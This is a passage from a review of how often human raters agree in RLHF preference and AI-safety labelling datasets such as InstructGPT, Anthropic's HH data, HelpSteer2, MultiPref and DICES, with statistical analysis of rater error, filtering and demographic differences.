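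To calculate agreement, the researchers ignored the confidence level and left out every comparison on which either person was indifferent. On pairs of summaries from one small model, raters matched researchers 77% of the time and researchers matched each other 73% of the time. The standard errors were 2 and 4 points, respectively, so the difference may be due to chance. In the training data as a whole, raters matched each other 72% of the time.

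Researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. They agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed, which suggests that they could resolve most disagreements through discussion. The 95% figure doesn't measure reliability, because the answers were no longer independent.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine completions at a time, and each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. The raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, compared with 77.3 ± 1.3% for held-out raters, who produced no training data.

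The held-out raters agreed with each other more than the screened raters did, which is surprising because they had not taken the screening test. However, they must have judged only evaluation comparisons, which had different instructions. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The higher agreement may reflect easier pairs or clearer priorities, so it is poor evidence that screening was useless.

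Anthropic's approach was looser. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers talked with a model and chose between two completions at each turn. They chose the more helpful completion for the helpfulness data. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful completion. The researchers let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and selected them for the quality of their writing rather than their labelling.

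Anthropic researchers later judged about 320 of these comparisons and agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues call this poor compared with OpenAI's results. They suspect the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was also several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 58% to 68%. But the dataset excluded comparisons where the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference, which should have raised agreement.

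| Project | Who is compared | Answers | Raw agreement | Corrected, if chance is one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Raters and researchers, one subset | Nine-point scale, ties dropped | 77% | 0.54 |
| Same | Researchers with each other, same subset | Same | 73% | 0.46 |
| Same | Raters with each other, training data | Same | 72% | 0.44 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Training raters with each other | Rankings, ties allowed | 72.6% | 0.45 |
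| Same | Held-out raters with each other | Same | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers and crowdworkers | Graded preference, weakest dropped | 63% | 0.26 |

The chance-corrected values for InstructGPT are the least certain. Its raters could declare ties, which OpenAI dropped before training. If the agreement figures include those ties, chance agreement was below one half and the corrected values are too low.

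### Researcher–rater and rater–rater agreement

It is tempting to read the table as a ranking, with Anthropic's crowdworkers at the bottom. But agreement between a researcher and a rater depends on two people who may differ in skill. If the researcher picks the better completion with probability a, the rater does so with probability b, and their errors are independent, then:

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

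If Anthropic's researchers were right 90% of the time, crowdworkers would have to be right about 66% of the time to agree with them on 63% of comparisons. Two crowdworkers would then agree with each other on only 55%. If researchers were no better than crowdworkers, two crowdworkers would also agree on 63%.

Crowdworkers could also agree with each other much more often than that. Bai and colleagues did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and report that crowdworkers often preferred completions with web addresses that didn't work. If all crowdworkers like such answers and all researchers dislike them, the members of each group will agree with each other but not with the other group. Without any assumption about errors, the 63% figure is consistent with two crowdworkers agreeing on anything from 26% to 100% of comparisons.

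The projects also chose their raters differently. OpenAI hired raters partly for their agreement with its researchers, using a soft cut-off of 75% for InstructGPT, so high agreement between the two groups partly reflects this selection. Anthropic measured agreement with crowdworkers it had not selected or trained to match its researchers. These crowdworkers had also written the questions themselves and knew what they wanted to learn, while the researchers had only the transcripts.

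### Two accounts of 63% agreement

Even if we assume that researchers and crowdworkers were equally good, 63% agreement has at least two quite different explanations.

In the rater-error account, every comparison has a better completion and each person finds it with the same probability a. Two people agree if both are right or both are wrong:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.63, so a ≈ 0.755

In the coin-flip account, 26% of comparisons are so clear that everyone gives the same answer. On the other 74% people choose at random, and so agree half the time:

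0.26 + 0.74 × 0.5 = 0.63

Collecting a third label for each comparison and counting how often all three match adds no information, because the agreement rate between two people already determines the share of unanimous trios, whatever the reason for their disagreement. When three people choosing between A and B are not unanimous, they split two to one, so exactly two of the three possible pairs disagree. If two people agree 63% of the time, the share of unanimous trios is always 44.5%.

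Four labels can separate the accounts:

| Split among four people | Rater-error account | Coin-flip account |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 32.8% | 35.2% |
| Three to one | 46.6% | 37.0% |
| Two to two | 20.5% | 27.8% |

The share of unanimous comparisons is nearly the same under both accounts, so telling which one fits from that share alone would take thousands of comparisons. The share of three-to-one splits differs by almost ten percentage points, so a few hundred comparisons might be enough. Three-to-one splits are more common when each rater has a 75.5% chance of being right, because random choices produce more two-to-two splits.

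The remedy for disagreement depends on its cause. If raters make errors, a developer can train them better or buy more labels for each comparison. The majority of three raters would be right 85% of the time, compared with 75.5% for one. If neither completion is better in the disputed comparisons, more skilled raters and more votes won't help, and the developer would do better to add a tie option or collect more distinct pairs.

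The accounts also imply different limits on reward models' accuracy. A perfect judge of quality would match 75.5% of crowdworkers' labels in the rater-error account but only 63% in the coin-flip account. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the preferences of raters outside their training group 69.6% of the time. That is close to the limit of 72.6% in the coin-flip account, but the limit of about 84% in the rater-error account leaves much more room for improvement.

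Real data presumably contain both errors and close calls, as well as lasting differences of taste, which fit neither account. But a result in the summarization paper suggests that errors played a large part there. When Stiennon and colleagues replaced a single rater's label with the most common of three, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. Under the coin-flip account, agreement would not rise, because the majority of three coin flips is as random as one flip. Under the rater-error account, it would rise to 78% if raters and researchers were equally skilled. Only part of the training data had enough shared comparisons for this test, and the researchers still usually collected one label per comparison because they preferred a larger dataset to a cleaner one.

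Random disagreement alone also doesn't easily explain Anthropic's data. On the same roughly 320 comparisons, Anthropic's reward model agreed with crowdworkers more often than the researchers agreed with them. If the disagreements were purely random, only luck could have given the model that advantage. Otherwise, it had either learned something about quality or picked up tastes that crowdworkers shared and researchers didn't. The agreement rates don't distinguish between these two explanations.

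### A committee of reward models as referee

Anthropic released its comparisons, and other researchers have used them heavily. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) looked for unreliable labels in this data. They had eight of the best reward models on RewardBench, a public test of such models, score both completions in every comparison. Then they counted how many models scored the crowdworker's choice higher.

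| Reward models that agree with the label | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| One to three | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| Four to seven | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All eight | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

Yeh and colleagues conclude that over 25% of the labels are doubtful, because at most three of the eight models agreed with them. (They count an even split, four to four, as high agreement.)

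One label with no support came from a conversation in which a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The crowdworker preferred a completion that suggested talking with the dog and letting it say what it needs to one that suggested a large bed and some toys. That looks like a mistake, although someone might have chosen the completion because it was funny.

To find out more generally what had gone wrong, the researchers drew 40 comparisons from each row of the table and had three people each relabel all 160. For each comparison, they said whether the chosen completion was better, the rejected one was better, both were good, or both were bad, and explained their answer. Their chance-corrected agreement was only fair to moderate on Landis and Koch's scale. The researchers find it reassuring that all three gave different answers on fewer than 10% of comparisons in each group, but this is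 a weak test because two out of three people will often match by chance.

From the answers and explanations, they identified six sources of unreliability:

- The crowdworker made a clear mistake.
- The question was a matter of taste, such as where to travel.
- People used different criteria, for example preferring a direct answer or a follow-up question.
- People saw the same fault but disagreed about how serious it was.
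- Both completions gave harmful suggestions.
- Both completions were wrong or irrelevant.

Clear mistakes accounted for 64% of the examined cases in which no reward model supported the label and most of the new raters rejected it. (Elsewhere the paper describes the 64% as the share of all human mistakes that fall in this group, which is a different claim.) If the 64% rate held across the whole group, these mistakes would make up less than 5% of the dataset, so "over 25% doubtful" does not mean that a quarter of the labels are wrong. Where the three new raters disagreed with each other, clear mistakes explained only 2% of cases, while different thresholds explained 37%, different criteria 29% and matters of taste 28%.

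The new raters often answered "both are bad" on harmlessness comparisons. In some, both completions explained how to cheat in an exam or kill birds. Anthropic's form didn't offer that answer, so the original crowdworkers had to choose one completion. Their choices on these comparisons may have been close to coin flips, whereas the clear mistakes on helpfulness look more like rater error.

The committee's verdicts fit that division. A perfect referee would contradict 24.5% of labels under the rater-error account and 37% under the coin-flip account. A majority of the committee contradicted 21% of the helpfulness labels and 39% of the harmlessness labels. This evidence is only suggestive, because the 63% figure combines both kinds of data and the committee may not be a good referee.

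### Is the committee a fair reference?

The new labels partly support the committee's results. The new raters agreed with an original label more often when more of the eight reward models matched it. When none of the models matched it, the new raters mostly preferred the other completion, so such labels are worth rechecking.

However, the eight models' votes on a pair provide less evidence than eight independent opinions would. All eight agreed in 44% of comparisons. If they erred independently and each had the same chance of being right on every pair, that chance would have to be about 90% to produce so much unanimity, and they would split four to four on fewer than one comparison in 200. They actually did so on more than one in 20. Some pairs must be much harder than others for all the models, or the models must share biases.

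The reward models on the committee probably share some preferences, since Yeh and colleagues write that such models typically learn from datasets like UltraFeedback, whose scores come from GPT-4. A committee trained on similar data can be unanimous because its members learned the same preferences. If any of them also learned from Anthropic's comparisons, they would agree with the labels too often, which would make the share of doubtful labels too low. The researchers chose models from outside the dataset to avoid repeating its errors, and they acknowledge that even top-ranked reward models may differ from what people prefer.

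The committee is weakest on harmlessness. A reward model can give two dangerous completions nearly the same low score, but the study's method records only which score is higher, so even a tiny difference counts as agreement or disagreement with the crowdworker.

### What cleaning achieved

Yeh and colleagues used the committee of reward models to clean the dataset. They reversed every label that no model supported, about 7% of the total, which makes sense if those labels were mistakes. They also removed harmlessness comparisons whose labels only one to three models supported, about 8%, which makes sense if both completions were bad. They kept everything else, including matters of taste.

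They then trained one copy of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on the original data and another on the cleaned data. GPT-4o compared their answers to 100 prompts, and the model trained on cleaned data won or tied 77% of the time. With so few prompts, the 95% interval is about 68% to 84%. Counting ties as half a win, as Redwood did, would have given a lower figure.

GPT-4o may favour the researchers' method partly because it shares the committee's preferences, not because the answers are better. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when the researchers cleaned the data with GPT-4o's own verdicts, GPT-4o rated the results lower than those of their method. Human judges would still be needed to show that people prefer the results.

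A second result is less persuasive. The model trained on the original data correctly predicted 72% of the preferences in its test set, while the model trained on cleaned data predicted 83% in a test set that had also been cleaned. Cleaning had reversed or removed many labels that were hard to predict, so accuracy would probably have risen even if the cleaned labels were no better.

### More recent figures

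The OpenAI and Anthropic figures in the table describe data from 2022 and earlier, and applying them to current models would be a mistake. Lambert writes that nobody outside the companies knows how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from AI. NVIDIA reported agreement of 0.89 for HelpSteer3 in 2025, but only for the labels left after filtering. Most of the other recent figures come from researchers who build public datasets and benchmarks.

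*Safe RLHF* (2023) gives the best evidence that the question raters are asked affects how often they agree. Crowdworkers agreed with each other on 69.0% of comparisons when judging helpfulness separately, 66.5% when judging safety separately, and 61.7% when giving a single overall preference. Some disagreement about overall preference is evidently about how to weigh safety against helpfulness, and better raters would not remove it.

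In the same project, researchers approved labels in spot checks more often than crowdworkers agreed with each other. The researchers inspected 10% of the labels and approved at least 90% of those when crowdworkers judged the two qualities separately. If the researchers had checked labels against fixed answers of their own, two crowdworkers who each matched 90% of those answers would have agreed with each other on at least 80% of comparisons. The crowdworkers agreed on fewer than 70%. Unless the inspected comparisons were unusually easy, the researchers must have accepted conflicting answers to the same comparison, as Redwood's staff may also have done.

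In *RMB* (2024), students agreed on 70% of comparisons for helpfulness and 86% for harmlessness. In *Safe RLHF*, agreement was slightly lower for harmlessness than for helpfulness, so neither kind of label is always more reliable. *RMB*'s raters saw a list of features to consider for each prompt and picked the five most important before deciding, which may have led them towards the same answer.

*HREF* (2024) has four human labels for each pair of responses, the minimum for separating the rater-error and coin-flip accounts. It reports leave-one-out agreement, which compares each rater with the others who judged the same pair. Agreement averaged 67% and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task. All 16 raters had passed a test on easy pairs by answering at least nine out of ten correctly, but this evidently did not make them agree on harder pairs.

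In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers scored 900 responses from AI assistants, with about five people per response. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.320 between one person and the average of the others, and 0.583 between OpenAI's model o3 and the human average. The comparison slightly favours o3, because an average of five people is less noisy than an average of four. The gap still suggests that individual scores were noisy but their average contained a real signal, since o3 could not have matched an average of random scores.

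The most recent of these figures needs the most careful interpretation. It comes from *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a safety benchmark in 13 language settings. Each query or response in the benchmark is either safe or unsafe under a specific rule. For each language and each of four kinds of text, ten people labelled every item in a sample of 20. Their labels matched the reference labels 81.6% of the time on average.

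Five language models produced the reference labels, and the researchers kept an item only if at least four of the five agreed on it. This removed the items most likely to divide people before anyone labelled them. An average over four kinds of text can also hide a low score on one of them. Three of the four kinds are queries, and the fourth is responses that the researchers wrote to be borderline.

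Accuracy against reference labels also differs from agreement between people. If the references are correct and people err independently, 81.6% accuracy implies that two people agree about 70% of the time, which is no higher than the rate among OpenAI's raters in 2020. If people share some of their errors, they agree more often. With ten labels per item, Zhao, Chen and colleagues could calculate the agreement rate directly, and could distinguish scattered mistakes from evenly divided opinion far more easily than a project with four labels per item.

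## Disagreement between raters in MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and DICES

Developers who buy several labels for each comparison usually publish only the average or majority answer, which hides how the raters split. Researchers can now see every rater's answer in MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and DICES. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 contain preferences between chatbot completions, while DICES contains safety ratings of conversations. The individual answers help show whether raters disagree because some are wrong or because they want different things.

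### Which pairs count as diverging

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, published the individual answers behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose makers had previously released only combined labels.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of completions | About 10,000 | About 12,000 |
| Raters | 189, from the recruitment site Prolific | About 1,000, from the vendor Scale AI |
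| Answers per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Rater's task | Choose the better completion, slightly or significantly, or declare a tie | Score each completion's helpfulness from 1 to 5 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with strong preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |

HelpSteer2's raters scored each completion separately, so the researchers worked out preferences from the scores. They counted a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as a strong preference.

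A pair is diverging if raters preferred opposite completions and at least one preference was strong. This excludes pairs with only ties and slight preferences. A tie alongside a strong preference doesn't seem to be enough either, because Zhang and colleagues put a pair in their high-agreement group if no rater rejected the majority's choice. The definition is therefore a stricter version of the reversal count.

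The share of diverging pairs depends on how many people rate each pair. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each rater independently misses it 10% of the time. Two raters will then split on 18% of pairs, three on 27% and four on 34%. MultiPref has more ratings per pair, which may explain part of the gap between the datasets. The example also shows that a share of 39% does not by itself rule out ordinary carelessness.

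### Ten causes of disagreement

To find out why raters diverged, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed the causes. Three of the researchers then independently classified 50 more pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the causes' shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one completion describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
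| Length | Asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, one completion takes 356 words and the other 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A comparison of two styles of hot pot appears as a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans imitate the poem "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | One explanation of Schrödinger's cat is more technical than the other | 10% | 10% |
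| Safety | One completion rejects physical punishment of pets and the other lists acceptable methods | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | One completion says it can't evaluate a garbled sum and the other tries | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | One completion helps to design a game about overthrowing the US government and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | Two completions object differently to a loaded question about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |
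| Errors in a completion | One completion suggests the wrong algorithm for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

The zeros for HelpSteer2 are probably due to its prompts. Nearly all of them come from conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share, while MultiPref includes prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. They conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes. Their list of causes can't fully support this conclusion, because it has no category for a rater who misread a completion or clicked the wrong button. The "errors" category covers the language model's errors, which raters may miss or weigh differently.

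The researchers also inferred the causes from the completions. They would presumably attribute a disagreement about the 356-word and 53-word answers to length even if one rater had read neither. They agreed only moderately with one another about the causes, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Yeh and colleagues, however, collected raters' explanations, and clear mistakes accounted for very little of the disagreement between their new raters.

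### Reward models and automated judges on divided pairs

If a developer takes the majority vote before training, a pair of completions that split raters three to one gets the same label as a unanimous pair. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models trained on these labels can still distinguish divided pairs from unanimous ones. Ideally, a reward model would give two completions similar scores when raters disagree about which is better.

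They trained one of their models to predict HelpSteer2's combined helpfulness scores. On new pairs, its scores for the two completions differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most called a tie. The average gap was 1.22 for diverging pairs and 1.34 for pairs with strong preferences on both sides. The researchers describe the gaps for divided pairs as similar to those for agreed preferences, although 1.22 is about halfway between the gaps for agreed preferences and ties.

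A second test measured how often a model would rank a strongly divided pair as more divisive than a pair with an agreed winner. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, even when trained on every individual answer. A small gap between a model's scores for two responses therefore did not indicate that people would disagree.

The researchers' alternative model predicts an average score and a spread for each completion, where a wide spread predicts disagreement among raters. It uses these to calculate the probability of each possible answer, from a strong preference for one completion to a strong preference for the other, and is trained to match raters' answers. It scored 0.615 on MultiPref, while predicting preferences about as accurately as an ordinary reward model. The best result on HelpSteer2 was 0.648, from a model that predicts the whole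 distribution of helpfulness scores. These are improvements, but even the best model would rank more than a third of such cases wrongly.

Automated judges also often picked a winner when raters disagreed. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner in 73.8% of diverging pairs, compared with 73.1% of pairs where raters agreed on a winner and 42.6% of pairs where they agreed on a tie. The pattern was weaker on HelpSteer2, where the corresponding figures were 57.3%, 64.6% and 51.9%.

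This affects safety because the judge tended to favour compliance over refusal. In diverging pairs where one completion complied with a request and the other refused, it preferred the compliant one 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Zhang and colleagues then used their reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. For 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge favoured compliance every time. A model that refuses whenever some users would want it to would lose points on these prompts. The judges date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

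### How filtering raises reported agreement

The researchers found the diverging pairs in HelpSteer2 only because they restored answers that its makers had filtered out. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe how NVIDIA built the dataset. Three raters scored each completion, and if their helpfulness scores were more than two points apart, two more raters joined. The makers kept the three scores that agreed best. The vendor removed the work of raters whom it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, the makers dropped completions whose remaining scores still differed by more than two points, which removed about 10% of the samples. In total, the makers and the vendor discarded about half of the ratings.

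In HelpSteer2, weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.706 after changes to the annotation process, and to 0.791 after the final filter. Some of the first increase may reflect better annotation, because HelpSteer2 clarified how its guidelines applied to difficult cases, such as whether raters should consider earlier turns of the conversation when judging coherence. But it introduced these clarifications alongside the filtering and doesn't report their separate effects.

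*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion dataset of direct comparisons, where the effect of filtering is easier to see. Raters used the same six-point scale as in HelpSteer3, scored −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The researchers again kept the three closest answers and dropped the comparison if those were more than two points apart. For example, the three closest of −3, −1, 2 and 3 are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so they would drop that comparison. They then dropped comparisons whose average rounded to zero, such as one with answers of −1, −1 and 1.

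Even random answers would do well after this treatment. Suppose three raters pick from the six answers with equal probability, without reading anything:

| Comparisons included | Published weighted kappa | Three raters answering at random |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.489 | 0 |
| Only those with answers no more than two points apart | 0.843 | 0.83 |
| Same, without averages that round to zero | 0.878 | 0.86 |

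The filter keeps only comparisons on which the raters gave similar answers, so agreement in the remaining data is high regardless of why the raters agreed. As with HelpSteer3, the filtered value is a poor measure of the raters' reliability, and the raw value of 0.489 is a better one.

NVIDIA's raters were not answering at random, because random answers would fail the two-point rule on 72% of comparisons and NVIDIA dropped only about 10%. The 10% figure is still hard to interpret, because a comparison with five valid answers can never fail. At least three of the five must favour the same completion, and three answers on the same side are never more than two points apart.

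Wang and colleagues had reason to filter HelpSteer2, since they wanted clean training data rather than a survey of opinion. They published the raw value alongside the filtered ones and acknowledged that some differences came from subjectivity and individual preference. But a reader who sees only 0.878 can't tell whether the agreement came from reliable raters or from filtering out disagreement.

### Safety ratings from about 100 people

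In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more ratings per item than preference datasets normally contain. The items are conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe reply. In the smaller of two collections, 123 people in the United States rated the last reply in each of 350 conversations. In the larger, raters in India and the United States gave 60 to 70 ratings to each of 990 conversations.

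Raters of the 350 conversations answered 16 questions about matters such as harm, bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" made the overall rating "unsafe". Just over 60% of ratings were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure.

Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as answering implausibly fast or giving every conversation the same label. They still found high disagreement among the remaining 104. With so many raters, the proportions are fairly stable. If 60% of them call a reply unsafe, a similar group would probably give a figure between 50% and 70%. Proportions can be stable even when individual opinions are not, just as 104 coin tosses usually come out close to half heads. The researchers acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences from noise.

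Company safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and their labels differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of them. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30% of the conversations, while the experts chose "safe" and the crowd "unsafe" on only 4%. The crowd may have missed dangers that experts are trained to see, or the experts may have applied a company policy stricter than public opinion. Recruiting another hundred similar raters would not show which explanation is right. A majority vote is also a lenient test for safety, because a reply counts as safe even if 45% of people consider it unsafe.

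### Differences between demographic groups

In the best-known example from DICES, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies, "Great! I will be here when you return!" *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García et al., 2023) reports that 61 of 104 raters called the reply unsafe. The share was 70% among the 23 Black raters and 36% among the 25 White raters, so majority votes within the two groups would have produced opposite labels.

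The history of racist violence in the United States makes this difference plausible, but showing that it is systematic requires evidence from across the whole dataset. The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, and chance alone would produce a gap this large between two groups of about 25 in roughly 2% of conversations, or about seven of the 350.

Homan and colleagues looked for demographic differences with a statistical model of about 101,000 ratings from 252 people. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect on its own, but some combinations did. East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to rate conversations unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to do so. They also report a strong effect of age, but describe its direction inconsistently.

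Indigenous raters reacted most to severity. Their estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while the chance for White raters differed by only 11 percentage points between the two. Only ten raters were Indigenous, so the result needs to be checked in a larger sample.

Individuals matter more than groups in this model, and demographic information adds little after accounting for how strict each rater is. A version with a separate baseline for each rater and each conversation, but no demographic information, explains 58.8% of the variation in ratings. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raises this to 60.4%, and allowing demographic factors to interact does not raise it further. The comparison slightly understates the effect of demographics, because the raters' own baselines already absorb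 any general strictness that a group shares.

A larger study of images found significant but small differences. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) had 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity rate 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts. Overall reliability was only 0.24, partly because the researchers had deliberately picked images that earlier raters disagreed about.

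When raters were asked how harmful they personally found an image, Black raters gave a higher score than White raters with a probability of 0.57, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.55 for women compared with men, and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. The gender and ethnicity gaps narrowed when raters were asked how harmful others would find the image, so part of the difference depends on whose reaction raters think they are reporting.

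Rastogi and colleagues also divided agreement within each group by the group's agreement with outsiders. The ratio was 1.39 for young Black raters, the most cohesive group, but close to 1 for most others. If young Black raters' agreement with outsiders was about 0.24, their agreement with each other would be about 0.33, which still leaves a great deal of disagreement. A developer therefore can't learn what each group thinks by recruiting one person from it.

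Some apparent disagreement may come from how raters use the answer scale. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, point out that two people can consider an image equally harmful and still give it different scores, for instance because one uses only the ends of the scale. They propose checking whether a rater gives higher scores to items that others are more likely to consider unsafe. If so, the rater may share their sense of severity but use the numbers differently. Averaging or voting on raw scores would count this as a difference of opinion.

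### Error or information?

People who regard disagreement as a fault to be fixed can argue that better procedures remove much of it. HelpSteer2's raters interpreted its questions differently until its makers clarified them. OpenAI's researchers could apparently resolve most of their disagreements about summaries by discussing them. Some disagreement also comes from raters who answer the same question differently the second time, which is hard to describe as a difference in values. And the specialists in Chinese painting who disagreed about individual pairs produced very similar rankings overall, as one would expect if they shared a standard and applied it imperfectly. On this view, a project that preserves every careless answer as a perspective trains its models on noise, and in safety work it may also treat a rater's failure to notice a danger as a legitimate opinion.

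HelpSteer2's performance gives this position some support. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on several datasets and tested each version on RewardBench. The model scored 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2 and 73.9% after training on Anthropic's much larger dataset. But HelpSteer2 also had newer completions and more detailed ratings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

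Others reply that instructions can make raters agree without resolving the underlying disagreement. A rule to prefer shorter answers would end the dispute about the gold and silver necklace, but only by replacing the users' preferences with the developer's. Majority voting also overrides some users' preferences. If 60% of people prefer long answers and 40% prefer short ones, a model trained on the majority labels learns to write long answers for everyone. The same people are often outvoted each time, and for safety labels they may be the ones with the most reason to recognise a particular harm, as in the lynching example. A project can also raise its agreement rate by hiring raters who resemble one another, but this would make its labels less representative.

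Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested whether disputed comparisons are useful for training. They built four training sets, each with 2,000 of OpenAI's comparisons of summaries: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a balanced range of agreement levels, and a random selection. They trained a reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons from the same data.

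The reward model trained on a range of agreement levels was the most accurate, and the one trained on the low-agreement set was clearly the least accurate. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that raters agree most when one summary is obviously worse, so a model trained only on such cases may learn superficial differences. It can learn subtler differences from harder comparisons. The low-agreement set included cases like one on which 22 raters split evenly, and a model can learn little from such cases about which summary is better.

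The researchers also compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the two rankings are identical.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
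| Random selection | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The range of agreement helped with coherence and relevance, but the high-agreement set was far better for factual consistency, which matters more for safety. These correlations are probably noisy, because the random set had nearly the same mix of agreement as the balanced one, yet their correlations for factual consistency were 0.69 and 0.35.

The experiment is good evidence against training only on comparisons that everyone finds easy, at least for summaries. It is weaker evidence for seeking out disagreement, because the random selection did about as well as the deliberate mix. The test comparisons were also a random sample, which favoured models trained on a similar mixture. Gooding and Mansoor say that broader conclusions would require other tasks. They did not test safety labels, where a disputed item may involve a rare danger rather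 than a subtle point of style.

Whether a project should reduce disagreement depends largely on what it asked its raters to do. Mishra and colleagues distinguish trained raters, who apply detailed guidelines, from crowd raters, who give their own view. Redwood's injury labellers applied a definition, so a disagreement meant that the definition was unclear or that someone had misapplied it. DICES's crowd raters gave their own views of safety, so their disagreement is part of the result.

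A single comparison in general preference data may involve both a wrong dose of medicine and a matter of tone. If the dataset still contains the individual answers, a developer can correct the label on the dose and keep the disagreement about tone. Real differences between raters are the more plausible explanation for disagreements over taste in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Most of these differences seem to be between individuals rather than demographic groups, and distinguishing a lasting preference from a passing one requires asking the same person again.

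## Raters who contradict themselves in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many preference labels record no lasting preference. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training a model on people's judgements.) They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. Their own evidence comes from two public datasets in which people gave scores instead of choosing between completions.

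PRISM is the larger of the two datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries hold 8,011 conversations with language models. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the person scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" (1) to "Perfect" (100). The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation alone, giving two answers per turn, which the person also scored.

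In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts, without answers, from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). A language model had written 11 versions of each of 5,692 seed prompts, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and the researchers picked the 150 from these, mostly borderline ones.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. A program scored each pair's similarity in meaning, up to a maximum of 1. The researchers kept pairs that scored at least 0.9 in PRISM and at least 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as conflicting if the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of a rater's score differences. The median rater gave conflicting scores to 56.4% of their similar pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

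### Similar prompts, different answers

Similar items may deserve different scores, so a rater who scores them differently is not necessarily inconsistent. This is a serious problem in PRISM, where a person who gives one model's answer 80 and another's 40 is doing what the form asks. If the researchers match pairs on the prompt alone, those two scores count as a conflict.

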